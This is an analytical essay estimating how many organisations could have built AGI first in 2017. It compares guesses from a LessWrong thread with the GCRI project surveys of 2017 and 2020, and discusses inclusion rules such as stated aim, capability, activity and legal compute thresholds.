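# How Many Organisations Could Build AGI First: Estimating the Field of 2017

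## The question and the guesses made in June 2017

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason and act across roughly the full range of tasks people can do. The AI systems in use in 2017 were narrow, which means each did one kind of task. A program that could beat the world's best Go player, for example, could not read a letter or plan a journey. Some companies, university groups and individuals were trying to build AGI, but how many there were and which would build it first was largely guesswork.

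In the week of 19 to 25 June 2017, a handful of people tried to estimate how many organisations could build AGI first. They posted their guesses on LessWrong, a discussion site whose members often write about reasoning and the risks of AI. Each guess took a few lines and nobody defended theirs at length, but the guesses raise most of the difficulties that a careful estimate must address.

The number of organisations that could build AGI first matters for safety because whichever one succeeds decides how carefully to build the system and who controls it. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that, if AI was coming anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first" (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). The two went on to help found OpenAI, and by 2017 two of their co-founders feared that Musk would end up with sole control of AGI, according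 to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. The number also determines which policies are practical, since a government can inspect five laboratories or hold them to a common rule but can hardly do either with a thousand. In some models of an AI race, the number of rivals also changes how much risk each one accepts.

The term AGI is older than most of the organisations that now use it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who applied it to systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used wherever a job would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The two men spread the term and later worked at opposite ends of the field that LessWrong was trying to count. Legg co-founded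 DeepMind, while Goertzel became a leading figure in a much smaller and poorer research community.

Sources still define AGI differently. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test for it with ten groups of mental abilities taken from research on human intelligence, and deliberately leave out physical skills and specialised economic know-how. Burnell and colleagues also use ten faculties, but compare the machine with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Expert surveys have often asked instead about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. A machine might pass a test of reasoning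 and memory years before it could do most jobs, and the laboratory that meets one definition first need not be the first to meet the other. Which definition is chosen makes little difference to who was trying in 2017, when nobody was close to meeting any of these definitions, but it matters much more when judging any claim that somebody has since built AGI.

### The field in mid-2017

DeepMind was the obvious front-runner. Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010 with the mission to "solve intelligence", and Google bought it in 2014. Business Insider put its staff at around 400 in 2016, about twice as many as less than a year before. In May 2017, a month before the LessWrong thread, its program AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked Go player. *2017* (2017), DeepMind's review of that year, also covers AlphaGo Zero, a version from the autumn that learned Go with no human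 knowledge of the game. Although a Go program is narrow AI, observers took these results as evidence about AGI because the method, neural networks that improve by trial and error, did not depend on anything specific to Go, and DeepMind meant to apply it to other hard problems.

Google also had a second laboratory, Google Brain, and apparently more computing power than anyone else. In an email of 12 July 2017 that OpenAI (2024) later published, its co-founder Ilya Sutskever estimated that Brain had around 100,000 GPUs, the graphics chips used to train neural networks, that Facebook's AI laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000, and that DeepMind had rented 5,000 from Brain for AlphaGo. OpenAI had 600. Sutskever was estimating rivals' private hardware in a message that argued for raising more money, so the exact figures are unreliable. But even if he overstated Brain's holdings fivefold, Google still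 had more than thirty times as many GPUs as OpenAI.

OpenAI was then an eighteen-month-old nonprofit with 55 staff, openly trying to build AGI. It had launched with a funding commitment of $1 billion but received far less. In a later account of its quarrel with Musk, OpenAI (2024) gives the nonprofit's total as under $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. Early in 2017 OpenAI's leaders had realised that AGI would take vast amounts of computing and therefore billions of dollars a year, which was more than any of them thought a nonprofit could raise.

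Facebook, Baidu, Microsoft, IBM and other large firms also ran AI laboratories, though much of their work served existing products. University groups were losing ground. Sutskever explained why in another of the emails OpenAI released, written a week before the thread opened. In the past, a large computing cluster let its owner run more experiments at once. He thought this was a modest advantage, and an academic laboratory could still compete with Google. Once engineers learned to use hundreds of chips for a single experiment, the smallest cluster needed to keep up became 10 to 100 times as large.

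A separate group of people had used the name AGI for their own work for years. They had held an annual conference since 2008, with Goertzel and the theorist Marcus Hutter among its organisers. Many of them worked in small groups with little money, often on designs other than large neural networks. A count of projects that use the AGI label will include many from this community but little of Google's work.

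### The LessWrong exchange

In *Open thread, June. 19* (2017), a weekly page for remarks too minor for their own post, someone asked how many teams in the world were working on AGI and whether a list existed. They had already asked a Facebook group on AI safety.

The early replies leaned towards a small number. One participant answered "not many at all", because people might be working on something they called AGI without making progress on the general part. This participant thought that researchers in transfer learning (getting a system to use what it learned on one task for another) came closest. Another suggested that fewer people might be working explicitly on AGI than on AI safety. The replies also listed reasons to avoid building AGI: firms were earning plenty from ordinary software and would have nothing further to sell if a system maintained and upgraded itself, the law did not settle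 who would be responsible for its actions, and programmers did not want to put themselves out of work.

The commenters then discussed secrecy, which affects whether a list could exist at all. One argued that if the only real reason to build AGI is to take over the world or solve some other enormous problem, serious builders will not advertise it on a web page. Others quickly named Goertzel, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, and most of the founders of AI as exceptions. In a further reply, a commenter said that flying machines had many inventors and nearly all were public about their goal, yet a dark horse still won. The same commenter doubted that a dark horse would win this time, because of Google. If Google could not turn its existing line of systems into an AGI in less than ten years, then either the company was incompetent or neural networks were too weak, and the commenter believed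 neither. This claim is unusually definite for a casual thread, and it can be checked in mid-2027.

The first estimate, which its writer called speculation, was about 1,000 teams. Of these, 950 had no chance, at least 20 working with neural networks had some chance of success, and about 20 others might have decent ideas of a different sort. On this view, about 4 percent of the field mattered. The groups add up to 990 rather than 1,000, a small discrepancy for a speculative figure.

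A reply claimed "approximately the same priors", meaning the same starting beliefs, and then gave a rather different picture. It sorted the field into three tiers, or classes of organisation that an estimate treats alike:

- 10 large companies, with most of the probability, "and 50 percent it will be Google";
- 100 university professors and startups, whom Google would buy if they made anything meaningful;
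- 1,000 "freaks", the writer's word for lone enthusiasts.

Both guesses put the total at roughly a thousand, but they have little else in common. One divides the field by technical approach and rules out most of it. The other divides it by size and wealth, and leaves open whether the thousand enthusiasts have any chance. The remark about buying startups had a good precedent in DeepMind, but it makes the 50 percent ambiguous, because it is unclear whether Google would count as the winner if it bought a startup that had already built AGI. It is also unclear whether the 50 percent is Google's chance against everybody or only its share of the large companies' chance. If those companies together had an 80 percent chance, Google's would be 40 percent on the narrower reading.

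A third participant thought 10 large companies was too few and named 17 organisations from memory. Nine were American technology firms: Google, Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle, Salesforce and Palantir. Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent came from China, Samsung from South Korea, Toyota from Japan and Infosys from India. The other two were the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates and the Chinese government.

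When somebody expressed surprise that all 17 could be working on AGI, the compiler gave reasons for most of them, mainly about motive and means. Apple had money to spare and a weak assistant in Siri. Palantir wanted military contracts that covered a wide range of analysis. Bridgewater was building software to replace its founder, Ray Dalio. The compiler gave no reason for Toyota or Infosys, and the objector was not persuaded that the others were doing AGI research. The only reason given for the Chinese government was the geopolitical stakes. A month later Musk sent his colleagues a news article about Beijing's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The plan confirms the ambition, but it was for AI in farming, manufacturing and surveillance, which is some way short of an AGI project.

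OpenAI is not on the list of 17. With 55 employees, it would have belonged among the hundred professors and startups, but its absence shows how people listing organisations from memory tend to name large, famous ones.

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who then headed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had included OpenAI the year before. Business Insider's *Google DeepMind is winning the race to develop human-level artificial intelligence* reported that when asked in 2016 who was leading, he immediately named DeepMind and called it the biggest group specifically focused on general intelligence. He then mentioned Facebook and Baidu, each of which "has an effort", along with "some others" and OpenAI. When pressed later to pick one, he chose DeepMind again. Bostrom knew the field far better than a casual commenter could be expected to, and his list is a quarter the length of the other one.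 The two lists share three entries, counting DeepMind as Google. However, he gave no probabilities and didn't specify how many organisations he meant by "some others".

### Three quantities under one question

It would be a mistake to read these answers as rival estimates of a single number, somewhere between 4 and 1,110. "How many teams are working on AGI?" can mean how many are trying to build it, or how many could succeed. People who ask often want to know something else again, namely how likely each one is to be first. That last quantity is a contender's share: the probability that it builds AGI before anyone else, on the assumption that someone does. (A contender is any organisation, group or person for whom that probability is not negligible.)

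| Answer | How many try | How many could succeed | Who will be first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 teams | About 1,000 | About 40 | No figure |
| 10, 100 and 1,000 | About 1,110 | No figure | Google, at 50 percent |
| List of 17 | 17 large organisations | The same 17, judging by money and motive | No figure |
| Bostrom in 2016 | Four, and "some others" | No figure | DeepMind, without a probability |

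Confusing the columns can produce false agreement as well as false disagreement. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, cites a study that found over forty organisations doing research on AGI as of 2017. The study counted groups at work on AGI, for which the LessWrong guess was 1,000, more than twenty times as many. Its figure therefore doesn't support the separate guess that forty teams had a chance.

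The number of contenders is also a poor guide to any one contender's share. If all 1,110 contenders in the three-tier guess had equal prospects, each would have a share of about 0.09 percent, but the guess gives Google more than 500 times that. Removing the thousand enthusiasts would shrink the field by nine tenths, yet Google's 50 percent need hardly change. A firm can also be capable of building AGI and still have a small share. If it would certainly succeed by 2045 but a competitor will very probably do so by 2035, it has almost no chance of being first.

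An organisation's chance of building AGI by a given date can also be confused with its chance of being first. In February 2016 Musk wrote to his OpenAI colleagues that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" within two or three years might not pass 50 percent but would likely pass 10. Those figures are not comparable to Google's 50 percent share, which is its chance of being first if somebody eventually builds AGI. A person could consistently give DeepMind a 10 percent chance of building AGI by 2019 and a 70 percent chance of being first whenever it comes.

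The difference between trying to build AGI and being able to build it is harder to handle, because an organisation's aims and means can change. In June 2017, OpenAI was trying but lacked the means. Apple had the means, but the LessWrong participants disagreed about whether it was trying. Counting organisations by their stated aim would include OpenAI and probably exclude Apple, while counting those with enough money and computing power would do the opposite.

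## Deciding what counts as a contender

The LessWrong participants never agreed on whether a firm has to be trying to build AGI to count as a contender. The answer affects the count more than any fact about the firms. In July 2017, one person who counted declared AGI laboratories named five. A few weeks earlier, a participant who counted firms with money and a motive had named 17 organisations.

### The dispute in the thread

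The participant who drew up the list of 17 defended it partly with an argument about cloud computing. Google, IBM, Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft were competing to rent out computing and software over the internet. The participant expected the most successful platform to be the one with APIs (the interfaces through which one program uses another) that customers could easily apply to many tasks, and thought research towards such APIs was equivalent to AGI research.

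Similar reasoning put other firms on the list. Facebook's research was broad enough to include Go, which DeepMind had also worked on. Soon after AlphaGo, Tencent produced a Go program about as strong as a professional player. Samsung did not want rival assistants to outperform its own, Bixby, and also needed AI for military technology and connected devices.

The objector replied that this definition was much broader than usual. They counted only research explicitly aimed at AGI, and said that in their experience most researchers would not equate versatile APIs with AGI.

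The objector's view described 2017 better. Cloud AI services were then mostly separate tools for tasks such as recognising speech, labelling photographs and translating text. An image-labelling service can have customers in farming, medicine and retail even though it only labels images, so serving many industries is poor evidence of a wide range of abilities.

However, the objector's definition misses teams that might build AGI without setting out to. If general ability comes from modelling the world as well as possible, then a company that ranks posts in a news feed or trades shares by algorithm has a commercial reason to move in that direction, whatever it calls the work. Later events gave each side some support. In 2020 OpenAI began selling access to a general-purpose language model through an API, which is roughly the product that proponents of the broad view had in mind. But OpenAI had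 aimed to build AGI years before it had anything to sell, and neither Oracle nor IBM was first to sell such a product, though both already had cloud businesses.

### Three tests

The objector was using a stated-aim rule, which counts only projects that say they are trying to build AGI or whose work is plainly directed at it. The first thing to check is a dated statement of purpose, such as a founding announcement or mission statement. If there is none, the test is whether the work would make sense as anything other than an attempt at AGI.

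About three weeks after the thread, Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI, sorted the main laboratories by aim in the weekly newsletter *Import AI* (Clark, 2017). He described five as AGI efforts: DeepMind, OpenAI, the startup Vicarious, Jürgen Schmidhuber's company Nnaisense and a new group at Microsoft. He classed Amazon and Apple as applied AI, and placed Facebook's laboratory between an advanced research facility and an AGI lab. His list omits Ben Goertzel's projects, even though AGI had been their declared aim for years.

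Under a strict stated-aim rule, an organisation can become a contender by announcing a new goal, with little change in its staff or computers. Microsoft did so on 12 July 2017, when it announced Microsoft Research AI, a group of about 100 people formed largely by reorganising researchers it already employed. The group's declared purpose included developing "a more general, flexible artificial intelligence". *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) counted the group but noted that much of its work was not specifically about AGI.

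The rule also counts projects that merely use the term "AGI". Fitzgerald and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub and the company database Crunchbase, and found many projects that used the label but had no visible AGI research. One was a Python library for dates and times. Another was a medical technology company that mentioned AGI in its Crunchbase entry but not on its website. The researchers suspected that some of these projects used the term to attract attention.

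The rule also misses organisations that don't disclose their aim of building AGI, and it is unclear how to treat an organisation when only one person there has that aim. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, reportedly wanted to build AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no sign that Einstein, the company's AI project, was working on it, so they left the project out. That was reasonable for a survey of current work, though a chief scientist's ambition makes it more likely that the company will later pursue AGI.

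The compiler of the 17 was closer to a capability rule, which counts any organisation with the money, staff and computing power to build AGI, whatever its stated aims. The rule needs minimum figures for all three, because money alone would let in oil companies and banks. Even then, the list will include firms that are not trying to build AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues searched carefully for AGI projects at Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter and found none.

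More seriously, the capability rule leaves out organisations that will acquire the means later. OpenAI, with its 600 GPUs, would have fallen below any sensible threshold in mid-2017. Two years later, Microsoft invested $1 billion in it, explicitly to develop AGI.

A project's capability to build AGI is also hard to observe from outside. Projects often do not report their funding or computing power, and experts disagree about which technical approaches are viable. Fitzgerald and colleagues therefore used size as a rough proxy, though they thought capability was arguably more important than size. Statements of aim are public, which helps explain why a survey of published information would rely on them.

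The choice of rule should depend on how far ahead the estimate extends. A firm can announce a new aim in a day but needs years to assemble researchers and chips, so over two or three years a capability rule should miss fewer serious contenders than a rule based on stated aims. Over ten years or more, both aims and means can change. Somebody making a long-range estimate in 2017 would have done best to include every organisation that passed either test and give a small share of the probability to those that passed only one. Including an organisation by mistake adds little error if its share is small, whereas leaving one out means assigning it no probability.

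Either rule can include an activity test, which requires visible work rather than just a claim, such as papers, code or experiments from within a fixed period. This excludes the date-and-time library, but also any project that works in complete secrecy, the kind that some LessWrong participants thought most likely to be serious.

Requiring both a stated aim and activity removes most of the 17 entries on the list. In their 2020 list, Fitzgerald and colleagues count projects at five of its companies: Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent. They also count two at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a government institution, but both are research programmes on the brain and brain-inspired AI rather than the geopolitical project the compiler had imagined. IBM appears only for a project on brain-like computer hardware, which they exclude. They found no qualifying projects at seven firms they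 searched, including Alibaba, Amazon, Apple and Salesforce. Palantir, Samsung, Oracle, Infosys, Toyota and Bridgewater do not appear even among the rejected candidates.

### The inclusion rules of the GCRI surveys

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank that studies threats to human civilisation, has surveyed the field twice. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) appeared five months after the LessWrong thread. The 2020 survey updated it and re-examined the projects of 2017, so its rules determine the best available count for that year.

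Fitzgerald and colleagues define AGI more loosely than most, as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. They say explicitly that such a system need not be very advanced, so a group could qualify by working on one that was general but far less able than a person.

A project counted as active in 2017 if it had a visible update from 2015 to 2017, such as a research paper, a website change or a blog post. The update did not have to show progress, since a project might be doing its research in private. Projects that closed during those three years still counted. The 2017 total therefore includes projects active at any time in the period, and will be higher than the number active in the week of the thread.

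In a second activity test, the authors moved projects that claimed to work on AGI but showed little sign of doing so to a separate appendix, outside the count. This took judgement, especially for one-person projects. The authors counted the Robot Brain Project, Brandon Rohrer's open-source program intended as a brain for any robot, although nobody had recently updated its code and it seemed more active on Twitter. They did not count the AGI Concept Map, a GitHub page where the programmer Tom Rochette was writing up what he had learned about AGI. Both decisions seem reasonable, but another researcher could decide differently, and the authors call their method "fundamentally interpretive".

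For aims, they required that a project either identify itself as AGI or do research towards something people would consider AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. The second option is broad enough to include CLARION, a project at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute whose declared goal was to explain how the human mind works. It also includes the Human Brain Project, a European research programme with a budget of $1 billion over ten years, because the authors treat a computer emulation of a brain as a type of AGI. The programme's stated goals were to understand cognition, study disease and reduce experiments on animals. The authors excluded two other large brain programmes, the BRAIN Initiative in the United States and Brain/MINDS in Japan, as basic neuroscience. The Human Brain Project does differ from these in its use of simulation, but that is a weak reason to rank it alongside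 DeepMind and OpenAI as one of the largest AGI projects in the world.

The authors were much stricter about deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers and was the method behind AlphaGo. They excluded any group that worked only on deep learning and related techniques unless it explicitly said it was trying to build AGI.

There were two reasons not to count every group using deep learning as a contender. First, experts disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI. Some thought researchers could extend it that far, while others thought it was fundamentally limited and expected AGI to need different algorithms. The second reason was practical, since too many groups were using deep learning to examine one at a time. If all of them had been included, they would have far outnumbered the other groups, and the count would have shown only that deep learning was popular.

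Counting only organisations that had declared AGI as their aim was a sensible way to keep the survey manageable, but the omissions mattered more once deep learning turned out to be the leading route. The survey included DeepMind and OpenAI but left out Google Brain, even though Brain had collaborated with DeepMind on AGI research and, by Ilya Sutskever's estimate, led the field in GPUs. In June 2017, a week before the thread opened, researchers at Google Brain and elsewhere in Google had published the transformer, the neural network design on which OpenAI later built its language models. Google merged Brain with DeepMind in 2023.

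The exclusion also created a double standard. CLARION, with roughly 5 to 15 people, could qualify because of the work it did, while a deep-learning laboratory with many times its resources had to announce that it was building AGI. A minimum size would have dealt with the practical problem with fewer drawbacks. Fitzgerald and colleagues already classed a project as large if it had about 50 or more full-time staff. Admitting deep-learning groups of that size would have added Google Brain and some other corporate laboratories, but not the thousands of smaller teams.

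The total also depends on whether projects or organisations are counted. The surveys count projects, but the question of who builds AGI first is usually about organisations. Goertzel led two of the projects on the 2020 list, OpenCog and SingularityNET, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences ran two more. Counting independent contenders requires merging such entries. Google presents the opposite problem, because its two laboratories had the same owner in 2017 but separate leaders.

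### Six cases

The table applies the three tests to six cases as they stood in 2017. The AGI Concept Map is the example of a one-person website. Rochette last updated it in May 2017, so the later coding describes the page much as it was at the time of the thread.

| Case | Stated aim | Capability | Activity | Coding by Fitzgerald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | Yes | Yes, with Google's money and chips | Yes | Counted |
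| OpenAI | Yes | Not yet | Yes | Counted |
| Google Brain | No | Yes | Yes, mostly on machine learning in general | Excluded as not sufficiently focused on AGI |
| Palantir | No | Doubtful | No visible AGI work | Not listed |
| Human Brain Project | Only if brain simulation counts | Doubtful | Yes | Counted |
| AGI Concept Map | Interest in AGI, no plan to build it | No | Notes only | Listed separately, outside the count |

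A strict reading of the stated-aim rule gives two contenders, DeepMind and OpenAI. The capability rule gives the same total but a different pair, DeepMind and Google Brain. Only DeepMind meets both rules. The survey's own rules give three contenders.

Palantir does badly on every test. Its hopes of military contracts gave it a motive to make versatile software, but it had no declared AGI project and there was little sign that it had the research staff or computing power to start one. The Human Brain Project is the hardest case. Its budget averaged about $100 million a year, spread across well over 100 institutions, far below the billions a year that OpenAI's leaders expected to need.

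### Counting rules in recent law

Legislators have since set their own criteria for which developers count. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This training compute includes fine-tuning as well as the original run. A frontier developer is classed as large, and has heavier duties, if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

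The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and it lets the European Commission designate other models. Its duties fall on companies that put models on the European market, so a count based on the Act might miss a laboratory that built AGI and kept it for internal use. A bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It exempted universities doing academic research.

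All of these are capability rules that also test activity, because they judge a developer's means by what it has already trained, regardless of its aims. The California definition covers a company that trains a huge model purely to improve its online shop, but not one that has an enormous stock of chips and no large model.

These thresholds would have identified no frontier developers in 2017, since AlphaGo Zero, one of the most computationally demanding systems of that year, used several hundred times less computing than the California threshold. As chips improve, more developers can afford to cross a fixed threshold, and it may count too many. The California law therefore requires a state agency to review the definitions every year from 2027.

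The revenue test helps the law put its heaviest duties on companies that can afford them, but it is a poor guide to who might build AGI first. In 2017, DeepMind would have passed it through Google's revenue, while OpenAI, which was funded by donations, would have failed. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with a plan to release no product until it had built a superintelligence. As long as the company kept to that plan and had no other large source of revenue, it could not become a large frontier developer under California law, however close it came to building one.

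## Counting projects: the surveys of 2017 and 2020

In November 2017, Baum counted 45 projects that were trying to build AGI. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues re-examined the same period and found that at least 70 had been active. These two GCRI surveys are the fullest published counts of the field, and the difference between them shows that even a careful search can miss many projects. Both leave out most deep-learning groups, including Google Brain, for the reasons given above.

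### How the surveys searched

Earlier surveys of AGI research had compared the technical designs of selected examples, but Baum wanted to find every active project. He took names from 11 of those surveys, published between 2007 and 2016, and went through eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* and seven years of proceedings from the annual AGI conference. He also searched Google and Google Scholar by keyword, added projects he already knew about, and followed up the papers and websites he found. Two of his sources were online lists of AGI projects, so the kind of list the LessWrong question asked about existed by that November at the latest.

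Fitzgerald and colleagues did most of their searching between June and September 2020. They started from Baum's list, repeated his methods and read the issues of the journal and the conference proceedings published since his survey. They added three sources: Crunchbase, GitHub and suggestions from readers of the 2017 survey.

The researchers then judged 72 of the candidates to be active AGI projects in 2020. Another 69 were notable but did not qualify, mostly because they had stopped or were not working on AGI. A further 39 had the AGI label but little else.

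Both surveys relied on public information and searched mainly in English. Their sources also affected the kinds of project they found. A journal and an academic conference mostly lead to university researchers, Crunchbase leads to companies, and GitHub leads to small groups and individuals who publish code. Of these sources, Baum used only the journal and the conference, and his list contains many professors.

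For each project, the surveys recorded seven attributes:

- the type of institution, such as a university, a government body or a private company;
- whether its code was open to anyone, available on request or closed;
- any military connections;
- the country that led it, and any partner countries;
- its stated goals, such as benefiting humanity, advancing knowledge or making a profit;
- its engagement with AGI safety, from active to dismissive;
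- its size, in five classes.

In this process, which social scientists call coding, a researcher reads text about a project and assigns the project to categories. A university's country is easy to code, but a project's goals are much harder. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted only goals that a project or its team had explicitly stated, and on that basis just three of the company projects active in 2020 had profit as a goal. They suspect the real number is higher.

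### The results

The table gives the main results, using the 2020 coding rules throughout so that the columns are comparable. The first column covers Baum's original list. The middle column adds the projects that Fitzgerald and colleagues later found to have been active in 2017. A few projects had two types of institution, so the rows for institution type add up to slightly more than the total.

| | Active in 2017, as found in 2017 | Active in 2017, as found by 2020 | Active in 2020 |
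|---|---|---|---|
| **All projects** | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Private companies | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Publicly traded companies | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Universities | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Nonprofits | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Governments | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| **Size by full-time staff** | | | |
| Small (about 5 or fewer) | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Small-medium (5 to 15) | 12 | 21 | 23 |
| Medium (15 to 30) | 14 | 15 | 13 |
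| Medium-large (30 to 50) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Large (50 or more) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Countries** | | | |
| Leading at least one project | 14 | 20 | 23 |
| Leading or taking part | 30 | 36 | 37 |

Baum named DeepMind, the Human Brain Project and OpenAI as the three largest projects of 2017. The fourth large project in the recoded data is Blue Brain, a brain-simulation project in Lausanne. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started both Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, so half of the large projects came from one man's research strategy, which neither DeepMind nor OpenAI followed.

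The figure of 30 countries makes the field look more dispersed than it was. Only 14 countries led a project, and the other 16 took part as partners. A single consortium can add many countries to such a total. The Human Brain Project alone covers 19 in the 2020 data. Most of the projects Baum found were in the United States, and nearly all the rest were in countries allied with it. He found six in China, all small, but noted that some belonged to large organisations that could expand them quickly.

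By 2020, just over half of the 72 projects were at least partly in private companies. Thirty-two were led from the United States, five from China and four from Britain. The largest projects had more than 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest. Some of the smallest took up less than one full-time job and looked like one person's hobby.

Safety work was uncommon in both years. In the recoded 2017 list, 13 of the 45 projects were actively working on AGI safety, and the researchers could find no position on it for another 26. Some of those 26 may have been doing safety work without publishing anything about it.

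### From 45 to 70

The field hardly grew between 2017 and 2020, although the number of projects counted rose by 60 percent, from 45 to 72. Most of the increase came from projects that already existed in 2017 but that Baum had not found.

Of the 72 projects active in 2020, 33 were on Baum's list and 39 were new to the survey. Of those 39, 15 had become active after 2017 and 24 had already been active in 2017. Fitzgerald and colleagues also found BasicAI, a small project that was active in 2017 but had stopped by 2020. Adding the 24 and BasicAI to Baum's 45 gives 70 projects active in 2017, of which 57 were still active in 2020.

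The wider search explains much of the revision. Of the 39 new projects, 14 came from Crunchbase, 11 from GitHub and one from readers' suggestions. Baum's methods would have found the other 13 by 2020, although some might have been hard to find in 2017. At most 15 of the 26 projects from the new sources can have started after 2017, so those sources must account for at least 11 of the 24 that Baum had missed, and possibly all of them.

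Some of the increase came from hindsight. Six of the projects had no public presence in 2017. Their websites went online later, but those sites or other evidence gave an earlier starting date. Some founders may have kept their work private on purpose, while others may have been slow to put up a website. Without those six, 64 projects were publicly visible in 2017, and Baum had found 45 of them, or about 70 percent.

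Hindsight also affects the comparison between the two years, because only the 2017 total of 70 includes projects that came to light later. Counting only projects visible at the time gives 64 in 2017 and 72 in 2020, an increase of one eighth. That is a fairer measure of growth than 60 percent or the 3 percent implied by 70 and 72. Fitzgerald and colleagues also conclude that the field changed little compared with the differences between the two surveys.

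All 45 of Baum's projects stayed in the total, so changes in coding added nothing to it. The 2020 survey recoded 46 data points for those projects: 22 because the project itself had changed, 18 because the coding rules had, and six to correct errors or oversights. Ten of the 18 concerned size. Baum had estimated size informally and allowed "unspecified", while the 2020 survey used approximate staff numbers and put every project in a size class.

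The revised figure of 70 is probably still too low, most likely because a search in 2020 found surviving projects more easily than those that had disappeared. Twelve of Baum's 45 projects (27 percent) had stopped by 2020, but only one of the 25 projects added later, BasicAI, had stopped (4 percent). Nearly all of the 25 were small, and small projects should be at least as likely to fold as large ones. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that profiles on Crunchbase and GitHub usually stay online after a project ends. That should reduce the problem, but the large difference in survival rates suggests that it did not remove it.

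The revision changed the apparent make-up of the field more than its total. University projects outnumbered private companies by 20 to 11 among the original 45, but private companies led by 32 to 21 among the revised 70. Baum had searched where academics publish, so someone reading his survey in 2017 could reasonably but wrongly have concluded that AGI research was mainly academic.

However, the 25 additions included no large projects. Twenty-four fell into the two smallest size classes, and the largest was Graphen, a medium-sized private company. Baum had already found all six projects with roughly 30 or more staff. This is the most useful result in either survey for estimating who will build AGI first. If one of the large projects will most likely be first, raising the count from 45 to 70 makes little difference, but if small projects have a real chance, Baum's list omitted more than a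 third of the contenders.

### Project size and capability

That conclusion depends on whether size is a good guide to a project's ability to build AGI. The survey based its size classes on headcount as well as part-time staff, outside collaborators, publications, funding and progress on AGI. It used LinkedIn to look for the staff of projects that did not list them. For organisations that also did other research, it tried to measure only the part working on AGI. This probably explains why Microsoft Research AI, announced as a group of about 100 people, is classed as only medium-large.

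Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that size may be an "imperfect or even misleading proxy" for capability. A project also needs things that headcount does not measure, such as talented staff and good management. They accept that a small, underfunded group might build AGI first through luck.

The measure can hide great differences within the class of large projects. The class starts at about 50 staff and has no upper limit, so it includes both OpenAI, with 55 people in mid-2017, and DeepMind, which already had around 400 in 2016. *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* quotes Forbes figures that put DeepMind's spending on staff at about $243 million in 2017, far more than the roughly $135 million in donations that OpenAI's nonprofit received in total. The class also includes Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, whose staff were mostly trying to understand and simulate brains.

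A small team inside a large company can grow faster than an independent team of the same size. If early results are good, the company can give its team hundreds of engineers within a year or two, whereas the independent team has to persuade investors first. Baum makes this point about the Chinese projects, and it applies equally to small AGI groups at American technology firms.

Size is therefore most useful for dividing the list roughly in two. If AGI would cost billions of dollars a year, as OpenAI's leaders expected, a team of five with no rich parent company had almost no chance unless it grew enormously or found a much cheaper method. We cannot use staff numbers to rule out a cheaper method or to rank the large projects against each other. Money and computing power are better evidence for that ranking.

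### The surveys and the LessWrong tiers

The surveys' institution types roughly correspond to the three tiers of the LessWrong guess. In the table below, publicly traded companies represent the first tier, projects without an institution represent the third, and all other projects represent the second.

| Tier | LessWrong guess | Baum's list | Active in 2017, as found by 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large companies | 10 | 6 | 6 |
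| Professors and startups | 100 | 37 | 60 |
| Lone enthusiasts | 1,000 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | 1,110 | 45 | 70 |

The six projects in the first tier belonged to five companies, because Microsoft had two after its recent purchase of Maluuba, an AI company in Montreal. The guess of ten is therefore twice the number of large companies with an identifiable AGI project. Fitzgerald and colleagues also looked for a project at seven other big technology firms and found none. Including those firms gives 12 companies that had the means or the aim to build AGI, so ten was a decent guess for someone counting by capability.

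The guess for the middle tier also fits the surveys fairly well. The comparison slightly favours the guess, because the 60 projects include nonprofits and government institutes as well as professors and startups. But 60 is a minimum. If the true figure were 100, the surveys would have missed two in every five projects, about the same share of this tier that Baum's first search missed.

The surveys' counts fall far short of the thousand enthusiasts. Counting only projects without an institution is too strict, because some of the private companies were probably one person with a website. A much looser count includes all 28 small projects of 2017 and the 39 that claimed to work on AGI but showed little sign of it. That still gives only 67, and some of the 39 may have started after 2017.

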